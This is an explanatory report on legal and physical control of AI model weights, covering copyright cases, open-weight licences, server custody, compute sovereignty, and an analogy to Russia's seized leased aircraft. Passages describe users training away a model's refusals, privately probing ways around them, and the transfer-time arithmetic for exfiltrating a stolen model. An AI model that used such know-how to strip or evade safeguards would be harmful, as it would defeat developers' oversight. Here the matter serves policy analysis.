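GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of songs by Herbert Grönemeyer, Helene Fischer and others. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich found that two versions of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in a form that simple prompts could extract. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court treated this as reproduction inside the model, separate from the reproduction that happens when a user receives the text. The copyright exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not training the model.

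The court barred OpenAI from storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The judgment in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, provides for fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. If a model contains the lyrics, the ban in effect covers the model too. GEMA would then have a veto over keeping that model on German servers, without owning any part of ChatGPT. OpenAI has appealed. It argues that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

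GEMA won again in the same court on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that the court found storing the model on German servers was itself an infringement, because short prompts made it output substantial parts of the songs. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail and still counts as a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). That judgment is not yet final either.

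A London judge reached what looks like the opposite conclusion a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability had trained on pictures from Getty's library. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* recounts that Getty dropped its claim about training because the evidence indicated that the training took place on servers outside the UK. Getty also dropped its claim about the model's output after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. Its remaining argument was that Stability had imported the model into Britain as an "infringing copy".

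Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that offering Stability AI's model weights for download, followed by downloads in the UK, amounted to importation, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But she found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy", as quoted by IRIS Merlin, the Council of Europe's media-law database, and Getty lost that claim. She gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she called the question "both novel and important". Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in late 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026).

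The two courts disagree less than the headlines suggest, because they heard different claims. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty never claimed that the model stored copies of its pictures. The question on appeal is whether an article can be an infringing copy without storing a copy. GEMA argued that the model did store the lyrics, and offered the model's outputs as evidence.

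*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) offers a test that could fit both results. Lemley is a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, and Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale. They predict that American courts, which had not yet decided the question, will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. The same model could then be a copy of one song but not of another.

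A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a lyric has 50 pieces and the model gives the right piece a probability of 0.99 every time, it will produce the whole lyric in about 60% of attempts. At 0.9 it will do so about once in 200 attempts, and at 0.5 less than once in a quadrillion. The first case looks like a copy, unlike the last. The middle case depends on the software's settings, because the model will produce the lyric every time if an operator sets the software to always take the most likely piece.

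A finding that weights contain copies would affect others besides the developer. Lemley and Cooper note that copying the model, for instance by downloading an open-weight model to a company server, would also reproduce the works inside it, even if nobody ever prompted the model to produce them. A fair-use defence might still succeed. They also note that the US Copyright Office treats anything contained in weights as a fixed copy, though no court ruling supports this position. They consider the test they predict unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

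Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that adding a filter or making a model "unlearn" a work cannot undo an earlier infringement, and that a court stripping a developer of its gains might have to take the model itself. American law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies. But their argument depends on unauthorised training being copyright infringement, and two federal judges held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use on the facts before them. Anthropic settled one of those cases for about $1.5 billion after a ruling on the pirated books it had downloaded and kept, and that ruling did not depend on its model weights.

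### Servers, and who can be stopped

A server is physical property, so its ownership doesn't depend on authorship, and lenders accept racks of AI chips as security for loans. In most common-law countries a thief cannot pass on good title, so the owner can usually recover a stolen machine even from a buyer who bought it in good faith. English courts limit this kind of claim, called conversion, to physical things. In the United States, a Goldman Sachs programmer named Sergey Aleynikov copied the bank's trading code before leaving for a new job. An appeals court overturned his federal conviction in 2012, partly because the code alone was not "goods" under the law on transporting stolen property. Congress then widened the trade secrets statute.

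Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, proposes that ownership of the machine should determine ownership of the software only when nobody can trace the AI system to an owner. If the software sits on a server that one party alone uses, that party should own it. If it sits with a large cloud provider, Fagan would usually give ownership to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody. He would generally leave traceable systems with their originators.

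States are the hardest parties to stop by any of these routes. The owner of an American patent or copyright can claim compensation when the federal government uses it without permission, but cannot get a court order to stop the use. Foreign governments are often immune from suit, which leaves prosecutors to pursue the individuals who did the copying.

| Legal route | A thief | A licensee | A rival that trains its own model | A state |
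| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright in weights (unsettled) | Would forbid every unauthorised copy, whoever has it | Would forbid copying beyond the licence | Nothing | US government: compensation only |
| Patent on a training method | Little, since the thief copies the result and need not repeat the method | Forbids use of the method beyond the licence | Forbids the method, even if the rival found it independently | US government: compensation only |
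| EU database right (doubtful, EU makers only) | Would forbid taking or reusing a substantial part in the EU | Would forbid the same beyond the licence | Nothing | Would reach public bodies, with possible exceptions for public security |
| Trade secret | Damages, court orders and prosecution, while the secret lasts | Forbids disclosure or use in breach of confidence | Nothing, unless the rival knowingly uses a stolen copy | Possible compensation from the US government; little from a foreign one |
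| Digital-asset property | Probably nothing, because weights are copyable | Probably nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Contract | Nothing, if the thief agreed to no terms | Damages and loss of access | Nothing, unless the rival accepted terms of service | Binds a state only if it signed |
| Title to the server | Return of the machine, but not of copies sent elsewhere | Ends a customer's use when the rental ends | Keeps the rival off the machine | Usually requires legal authority and compensation for a seizure |

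## What does an owner keep after publishing the weights?

A developer that publishes its weights loses the trade secret, which was its best legal protection for them, and has to rely on a licence. If it posts the file on Hugging Face and later regrets it, it can delete its own upload, but it can't reach the copies on other people's machines or find out how many there are.

### What a release gives away

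Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has physical custody of a complete copy. Anyone with enough compute to run the copy also has operational control of it, and can fine-tune it without asking the developer. The agriculture ministry could run such a model in its own building, and neither the developer nor a hosting company could cut off its access by closing an account.

The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and a user with the weights can train the refusals away. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reported that no method could yet reliably prevent harmful changes to published weights, though researchers were looking for ways to make such changes harder. If the developer later improves the safeguards, only those who choose to download the new version get them.

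Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and code private. They can still sell access to the model on their own servers and decide whether to publish the next one. Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, has explored offering its most advanced version only through its own cloud, according to *Kimi's Tightrope*, published by Interconnected. A developer could keep future models from people who break its terms, but this would not deter those who are content with the model they have.

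### What the licences require

Many developers publish weights under licences written for ordinary software. The MIT Licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is nearly as permissive. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) explains why a developer can't easily add a ban on, say, weapons work to Apache 2.0. The licence grants broad rights without conditions on use, and it already lists every condition for passing the software on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, also rejects any licence that discriminates against a field of activity.

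Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models. Users must display the words "Built with Llama", and a company with more than 700 million monthly active users needs separate permission from Meta. Meta's acceptable use policy also lists things that users may not do with the models.

OpenRAIL licences, which came out of a research project called BigScience, include the forbidden uses in their terms. Stability AI chose one for its image generator Stable Diffusion 2. Henderson and Lemley quote that licence's bans on harassing people and on spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same bans on the recipient.

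Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 under the MIT Licence with one added paragraph, which requires large commercial products to display the model's name. A year later, it stopped calling the licence a modified MIT licence when it released Kimi K3, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog, which quotes both versions (Willison, 2026). The licence for *Kimi-K3* requires a firm that sells access to language models to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Other firms can build K3 into their products without an agreement, and anyone can use it internally.

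| Licence | Duties | Forbidden uses | Who needs further permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | Keep the copyright notice | None | Nobody |
| Apache 2.0 | Pass on the licence and notices, and mark changed files | None | Nobody |
| Llama | Display "Built with Llama" | Those in Meta's use policy | Companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| OpenRAIL | Bind recipients to the same bans | Those listed in the licence | Nobody |
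| Kimi K2 | Display the model's name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | None | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | As for K2, with exceptions for internal use and certified partners | Unlawful uses | Firms that sell model access and have over $20 million in revenue in 12 months |

Restrictions on use are less common than the publicity around Llama might suggest. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that 498 had a model card (the page on which a developer describes a model) and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Standard permissive licences covered 307 models, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, whose models made up 19.2% of the sample, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the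 licences refer to it.

Model cards often provide little safety information. Of the 500 models, 376 had safety-specific fields, but many contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, and the more popular models were no better documented than the rest. The sample measures downloads, which only roughly indicate use, since a company can download a file once and serve millions of people with it.

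Users of the 75 models without an explicit licence have no clear permission to copy the weights, but they need permission only if copyright protects weights.

### Why the restrictions may not hold

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that courts would enforce many of these licence terms. A copyright licence permits something the law would otherwise forbid. If nobody has copyright in the weights, as Henderson and Lemley think likely, copying them is lawful without permission, and a user who breaks the licence's conditions has not infringed copyright.

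The developer can still rely on contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "accept" on a download page has probably made a contract with the developer, but someone who gets the file from a friend has not. A developer that merely links to its use policy has a weaker case even against people who download from it directly. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website links to without making sure visitors notice them.

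Federal law may defeat the contract claim as well. The US Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. The federal appeals courts disagree about how far this preemption goes. In *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online, contrary to the terms that came with it. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the Seventh Circuit enforced the terms because they bound only the buyer. In *ML Genius v Google* (2022), a lyrics website that did not own the lyrics sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The Second Circuit held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim. A developer with no copyright in its weights would therefore probably have a better chance of enforcing its terms in the Seventh Circuit than in the Second.

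Copyright preemption is probably a greater threat to a ban on copying than to a ban on military use, because copyright does not include a right to choose which professions may use a work. Henderson and Lemley similarly expect clauses against competitors to be less enforceable than responsible-use clauses, partly because competition law and public policy also count against them. They think the federal statutes on hacking and on breaking digital locks offer developers limited help.

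When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order under such terms. Stable Diffusion was an obvious test case, because people were using open image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, which nearly all of the licences forbade. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of websites that made such pictures, under California's law against unfair business practices. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses to forbid, since private terms can discourage honest research and competition.

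### What can be said for the licences

Open licences are enforceable where copyright exists. In *Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the author of free software for model railways could sue for copyright infringement when someone ignored the conditions of his licence. If a court found copyright in a set of weights, the owner could enforce an OpenRAIL licence in the same way.

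Legislation can also restrict licensees where copyright might not. Under California's AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, developers of generative AI must require their licensees to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-made. A developer that learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. That duty comes from the statute, so it does not depend on the developer having copyright.

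Many companies will comply with a model's licence without finding out whether a court would enforce it. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley advises companies to check the licence before anything else and to plan for changes in its terms. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says that unclear custom licences carry a legal risk that real open-source licences do not. A cautious company can avoid that risk by obeying the terms or by choosing a model under Apache 2.0, and in either case the developer never has to prove its claim.

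### Llama and the Chinese military

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on a Llama model for military purposes. They came from three institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's leading research body, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Meta's terms did not allow military applications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024), and Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

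Meta could not take the weights back or turn ChatBIT off. It could have sued, but it would probably have had to ask a Chinese court to rule against the army's own researchers over terms they may never have accepted. Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* quotes William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, as telling Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China out. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, so the case is better evidence of Meta's lack of control than of any military gain.

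According to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, Meta changed its policy to allow US government agencies and defence contractors to use Llama in the same month that Reuters published its report. An American contractor that ignored the ban would have risked a lawsuit at home and awkward questions from the Pentagon, so it had good reason to wait for Meta's permission, while the Chinese researchers had much less to fear.

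### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor, an American company that makes a coding assistant, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer named Fynn found out within hours by intercepting the program's requests, one of which contained the Kimi model's name, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*.

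K2.5 had the same display clause as K2. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* puts Cursor's reported revenue above the threshold of $20 million a month, but Cursor's interface showed only the name Composer 2. According to Tech Newsday, Moonshot at first raised concerns about a possible breach, but its later public statement alleged none. In that statement, which Willison reproduces in a post of 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

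Cursor then acknowledged that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot did not say in its statement whether the partnership excused Cursor from displaying the name. The K2.5 clause contained no exception for partners, though Moonshot was free to waive it. Four months later, Moonshot included an exception for customers of its certified partners in the K3 licence.

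Moonshot never alleged a breach in court, so the episode doesn't show that a judge would enforce the clause. It does suggest that a licence can matter to a company with investors and a reputation. But the discovery depended on a curious customer noticing a model name that Cursor had left visible in its traffic.

### Which users a licence restrains

The main restriction in Moonshot's K3 licence applies to hosts, the users it can most easily find. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and analysts expect few customers to run it on their own machines, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3 services. The talks were at an early stage, but the report's unnamed sources said some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements. One unresolved question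 was how to audit usage, which Moonshot needs to know to calculate its share.

These agreements could also give the US government a veto. Interconnected explains that an American host could run earlier Kimi models without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit this, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. But a host that signs a revenue-sharing agreement is clearly doing business with a Chinese company, so the Commerce Department could try to block the transaction and sanctions could make it illegal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist.

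Licences therefore work best on large companies that operate in the open. A listed company has auditors, shareholders and assets that a court can reach, and a government supplier can lose its contracts. Both would usually rather pay or comply than become the test case for Henderson and Lemley's argument. Start-ups like Cursor have similar reasons to comply once somebody notices which model they are using.

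A foreign army, a fraudster or an anonymous hobbyist has little reason to obey a licence. So do people who download a modified copy from someone who has removed the original terms, and who may not know they existed. Acceptable use policies mostly cover harms that such people might cause, while the clauses on revenue and branding apply to companies that are easy to identify. Developers can therefore expect their licences to protect their income better than they prevent misuse, at least where the person misusing the model has the machines to run it.

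## What does possession of the servers and files give?

Physical custody of an AI model consists of custody of the machines that run it and custody of a readable copy of its weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not have a machine that can run it, and the owner of a warehouse full of AI chips may have no model worth running. The copy has to be readable because a developer can encrypt the file, which makes it useless to a holder without the key.

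### What each kind of custody allows

| Act | With the machines but no readable copy | With a readable copy but few machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | Duplicate an encrypted file, which is useless without the key | Make as many working copies as storage allows |
| Run | Run any other model the holder can get, such as an open-weight one | Run the model only after buying or renting compute |
| Alter | Change the machines' settings and network connections | Fine-tune the model, given some compute |
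| Inspect | Measure power use and traffic, and read any customer data that is not encrypted | Examine every weight and test the model in private |
| Withhold | Shut out everyone who relies on those machines | Refuse to share this copy, without affecting anyone else's |
| Destroy | End the service at that site | Destroy the model only if no other copy exists |

A cloud company that runs a model for its customers usually holds both the servers and the files. Holding the servers lets it cut off access immediately. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) describes a brief accident at a single AWS data centre in Virginia on 7 December 2021, when robot vacuum cleaners, banking apps and warehouses stopped working. A host could cause the same disruption deliberately.

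Someone with a readable copy of a model can test it in private, which matters more than access to the individual weights, since these mean little even to engineers. A developer that offers its model through an API can record what customers ask and close suspicious accounts, but it will not find out if someone with a copy tries thousands of ways around the model's refusals.

### Moving and running a trillion weights

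A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A link running at a full 10 gigabits per second would transfer the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

A running copy of the model normally has to fit in the chips' own fast memory. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, has about 140 gigabytes of it, so seven are slightly too few to hold the weights. Eight hold them with about 120 gigabytes left over, which the model needs to keep track of its current conversations.

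The danger from a stolen model file depends partly on what the thief wants to do with it. A thief could rent a server with eight chips, which may be enough to look for flaws in a bank's software. Replacing a public service like ChatGPT would cost far more. If one such server could answer 200 people at once, a service with a million simultaneous users would need 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips.

Training a model takes many more chips than running a single copy. The telecoms company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a Korean model with 519 billion weights, on between 1,024 and 1,536 H200 chips for about 73 days, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. At one byte per weight, A.X K1 would cross the same 10-gigabit link in seven minutes and fit on four of those chips. SK Telecom published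 the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can legally download them.

A data centre can slow a thief down by limiting how much traffic leaves the machines that hold the weights. At a thousandth of the speed, the one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to get out, which gives the guards time to notice. The limit does not stop an employee who can copy the file to a portable drive.

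A rival can also get some of a model's value without its files or servers. Cobazpost's *The classified frontier*, a repost of an April 2026 issue of the newsletter Exponential View, recounts Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, together held over 16 million conversations with Claude. They used the answers to train their own systems, a technique called distillation.

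### What the holder still lacks

Chips need electricity and cooling. One section of Adastra, a French supercomputer, has 112 AI chips and draws 36.6 kilowatts. At that rate, the 40,000 chips in the example would need 13 megawatts, and many AI chips draw more. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* points out that a region with a weak grid, too little water or poor network connections will struggle to run AI systems however good its software is.

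The holder also needs people who can keep the machines working. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's international studies institute (FSI) on a June 2026 workshop, found a wide gap between governments' plans for "sovereign" AI and what they could operate. Many projects lacked both clear funding and enough technical expertise.

Replacement chips usually come from abroad. CNAS counted 185 sovereign AI projects and found that Nvidia supplied chips for 45% of those that involved infrastructure. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American one. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a sovereign compute project outside China working without American technology in the near term. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies still has to buy from American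 chip and server companies.

Finally, holding a model's files gives no claim to the next version, which the developer can withhold. How much this matters depends on how quickly free models catch up. Exponential View reported in April 2026 that an open-weight model its author could download to his laptop would have been among the best six months earlier. If that is roughly right, a stolen copy of a leading model would lose its advantage over free ones fairly soon, though it would still be as capable as on the day of the theft.

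However, old weights do protect their holder from being cut off. The Stanford workshop took place five days after the US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the memo, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch" over models other countries relied on. Many governments now fine-tune open-weight models on local data, partly to avoid that risk. CNAS found that 14 of the 25 such projects that disclosed their base model used Meta's Llama.

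### Whose law reaches the machines

A state has power over machines on its territory, whoever owns them. If a firm in Seattle owns a data centre outside Lyon, French police with a warrant can enter it and take the servers, and a French court can give orders to the people who work there. But the police get the model only if the files are readable.

The US government can also exert power over the same data centre through its owner. Lehdonvirta and colleagues explain that the CLOUD Act of 2018 and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can give American authorities access to data held by American companies anywhere in the world. Researchers think China's National Intelligence Law has a similar effect on Chinese companies. Either government could also forbid its companies from serving customers it has sanctioned.

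Undersea cables show how power can move from territory to companies. Consortia of national telephone companies built the earlier transatlantic fibre-optic cables. Nearly all of these cables came ashore at a few places, such as Miami and Porthcurno in Cornwall, which gave the American and British governments power over them. Since about 2010, the big cloud companies have laid their own cables, which land in more places but have fewer owners, so the owners' home governments have gained influence.

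*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, a review of 775 projects, finds that American companies operate 48% of data-centre projects outside the United States, measured by investment value. This is a first estimate from public data and uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity. Washington can regulate chips already abroad through these companies, whereas export controls work best before the chips leave. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act would shield sensitive work from American and Chinese laws, but would raise costs and leave some gaps in capability.

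Governments have some choice about whose companies they let in. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mapped the data centres of six American and Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023. Countries that imported more from the United States or China also hosted more of that power's cloud infrastructure, but countries with a history of conflict with that power were much less likely to host any. The researchers interpret this as a sign that host governments choose deliberately. This is a correlation, so the cloud companies themselves may have avoided hostile countries.

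### Three levels of compute sovereignty

In a second study, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu asked which countries control their own compute. They divided the question into where the data centres are, which country's companies own them and which country's companies supply the chips. They surveyed nine large public cloud providers, which together hold about 70% of the world market, and counted their cloud regions, meaning clusters of large connected data centres. Of the 225 regions they found, 132 had AI chips.

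| Level | What they counted | Countries that qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | 26 AI regions in the US, 22 in China, 27 in the EU and the rest elsewhere | 33, of which 24 have chips suited to training |
| Cloud provider | American companies run 87 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6 | The US, China and a handful of European countries |
| Chip maker | American companies' chips account for an estimated 95.5% | The US and China |

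ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts the total at 33 countries, but other reports of the study put it at 32. Two of these are Keegan's *Just 32 countries have an AI data center* (2025), which also gives the figures for chips, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, which also gives the figures for providers. Brazil is the only qualifying country in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa.

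Counting regions understates how concentrated compute is, because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The United States and China have 36% of the AI regions in the survey, but CNAS puts their share of the computing power for the most advanced AI at 90%. The survey also leaves out smaller local providers and computers that are not open to the public, such as those in government laboratories.

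### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos shares the machine with two other American nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos staff moved Venado to a classified network, and in August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running there for research on subjects such as how plutonium ages.

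According to the newsletter Exponential View, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security officers and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The network there has no outside connection, so nobody could download the weights. Los Alamos did not mention the briefcases in its August announcement, so the newsletter is the source for that detail.

Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, far more than a single copy of a very large model needs. Los Alamos therefore has both the file and the means to run it for many scientists. OpenAI could cut off an ordinary customer by closing an account, but to end the laboratory's use of o3 it would have to persuade the laboratory to delete the file. It also cannot monitor the scientists' questions over the network. But any newer model would have to come from OpenAI, and somebody would have to carry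 it in. Los Alamos did not disclose whether its staff can read or fine-tune the weights, or only send questions to the running model.

### Who holds what in Stargate UAE

OpenAI announced a much larger project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The partners are the Emirati AI company G42 and the foreign firms Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI presents the project as part of a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government".

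G42 has the buildings of the Stargate UAE data centre. Its subsidiary Khazna is developing the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), and IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 is paying for the construction. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Converge Digest reported that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the data centre, while Nvidia supplies the computers and Cisco supplies the network.

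The US government has some influence because it must approve exports of advanced chips. Its approval of exports to G42 sped up construction, according to UAE Preferred. The approval suggests G42 will own at least some of the chips, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement who owns them.

To serve its models from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to load their weights onto machines that the Emirati police can reach. If the UAE's government took over the site, it would get the machines and any readable files the operators had not deleted. It would lose Oracle's and OpenAI's engineers, and Washington could stop Nvidia from replacing failed chips. According to the Stanford memo, countries that use a scarce resource as leverage over AI suppliers may be able to do so only once, because the suppliers will then go elsewhere.

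## What do Russia's leased aircraft and frozen reserves show about title and possession?

If the UAE took over the Abu Dhabi data centre, OpenAI would keep whatever legal rights it had in its weights. There is no well-documented case of a government doing this to a foreign developer's model, so the best evidence on how such a dispute might go comes from other kinds of property. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying planes owned by foreign leasing companies, and Western financial firms held bonds and cash belonging to Russia's central bank. In both cases the holder kept the property and the owner went to court.

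### How Russia kept the aircraft

Many airlines rent their planes from leasing companies (lessors). On 25 February 2022 the EU banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave lessors until 28 March to end their existing leases. At the time, an estimated somewhat over 500 foreign-leased aircraft, worth around $10 billion, were in Russia. The lessors demanded their planes back. An English court later found that the lessors had the right to immediate possession once the airlines defaulted under the leases, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

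On 5 March, Russia's aviation agency recommended on its website that airlines stop flying foreign-owned leased planes abroad, where the owners could repossess them. Five days later, Government Resolution 311 banned the return of leased aircraft to foreign lessors. A law of 14 March then let airlines enter the planes in Russia's own aircraft register. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Billions up in the air* quotes the transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, as saying on 22 March that Russia had already transferred almost 800 aircraft and that "the aircraft are staying here". His figure is higher than estimates of the leased fleet, probably because it included planes that Russian companies owned but had registered abroad.

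Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft can be on only one country's register at a time, and that country issues its certificate of airworthiness. Most of the leased planes were registered in Bermuda and Ireland. Bermuda suspended its certificates on 12 March because sanctions prevented its officials from confirming that the planes were safe, and Ireland did the same within days. Russia issued its own certificates, which were enough for domestic flights. Other countries did not have to accept them, and lessors could ask courts in those countries to hold any plane that landed. In June 2022 a court in Colombo stopped an Aeroflot Airbus from leaving Sri Lanka at the request of its Irish lessor. Russia protested, the court lifted its order within days, and the plane flew home.

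The sanctions also covered spare parts and maintenance, and Airbus and Boeing stopped supporting their planes in Russia. Airlines took parts from parked aircraft and bought others through intermediaries in third countries. The restrictions must have made the fleet more expensive to run, but they did not ground it. More than three years after the invasion, most of the aircraft in the main English case were still in Russia and carrying passengers, according to the London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025).

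### What the London court held lost

Six groups of lessors sued their insurers in London over 147 aircraft, 16 separate engines and one other piece of equipment, together insured for over $4.5 billion. Each lessor had "war risks" cover for listed causes, such as seizure by a government, and "all risks" cover for everything else. The insurers therefore disagreed about who had kept the planes. The all-risks insurers would have to pay if the airlines had made a commercial decision to keep them, and the war-risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian state had caused the loss.

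According to the court's summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), Mr Justice Butcher ruled on 11 June 2025 that the lessors lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when the Russian export ban came in, and that the war-risks insurers had to pay. He also rejected the insurers' argument that EU and US sanctions prevented them from paying.

The planes were intact and in daily use when the judge found that the lessors had lost them. Vedder Price's *Success for Aircraft Lessors in Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* explains that he reasoned that the Russian ban had deprived the lessors of possession and so counted as "restraint" or "detention" under the policies. The lessors had a right to immediate possession, but it had not given them physical control of the planes and did not count as possession under the policies. The judge therefore held that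 they could not recover under the section for aircraft in their own possession and had to claim under the section for planes out on lease whose loss the airline's insurance had not covered.

AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, won just over $1 billion, about half of what it had sought under its all-risks cover, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A law firm's summary on Legal 500 gives the total award as £809 million and describes it as the largest a UK court has ever made. The total is well below the insured value partly because several claimants had already settled. Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute* lists two lessors that settled before or during the trial and two more, including AerCap, that settled with some of their insurers.

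On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave Fidelis, Lloyd's and Chubb permission to appeal the judgment on several points, including whether there had been a "total loss", according to 7KBW's *War risks insurers permission to appeal* (2026). If the insurers succeed on that point, an owner that has been without its planes for years might not have lost them in the sense the policies require. The law firm Stewarts describes a second set of claims, due for trial in late 2026, in which lessors want payment from the British reinsurers of the Russian airlines' own policies. The English court will apply Russian law to those claims. Other lessors have sued in Ireland and the United States.

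In 2023 a Russian insurer paid the lessor AerCap $645 million for 17 aircraft and five spare engines leased to Aeroflot and its subsidiary Rossiya, and other lessors made similar deals. The airlines could already fly these planes at home, but settling with the owners removed the risk that a foreign court would seize them. Clean title was evidently worth hundreds of millions of dollars even to the side that had the planes.

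### How the West kept the reserves

A central bank holds reserves of foreign currency, mostly as other governments' bonds, to pay for imports or support its own currency. The bonds are entries in the books of a depository, a firm that keeps securities for investors and settles their trades. The Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court* (2026) puts the Russian assets that Western countries froze in 2022 at roughly $300 billion, about two-thirds of which were at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels.

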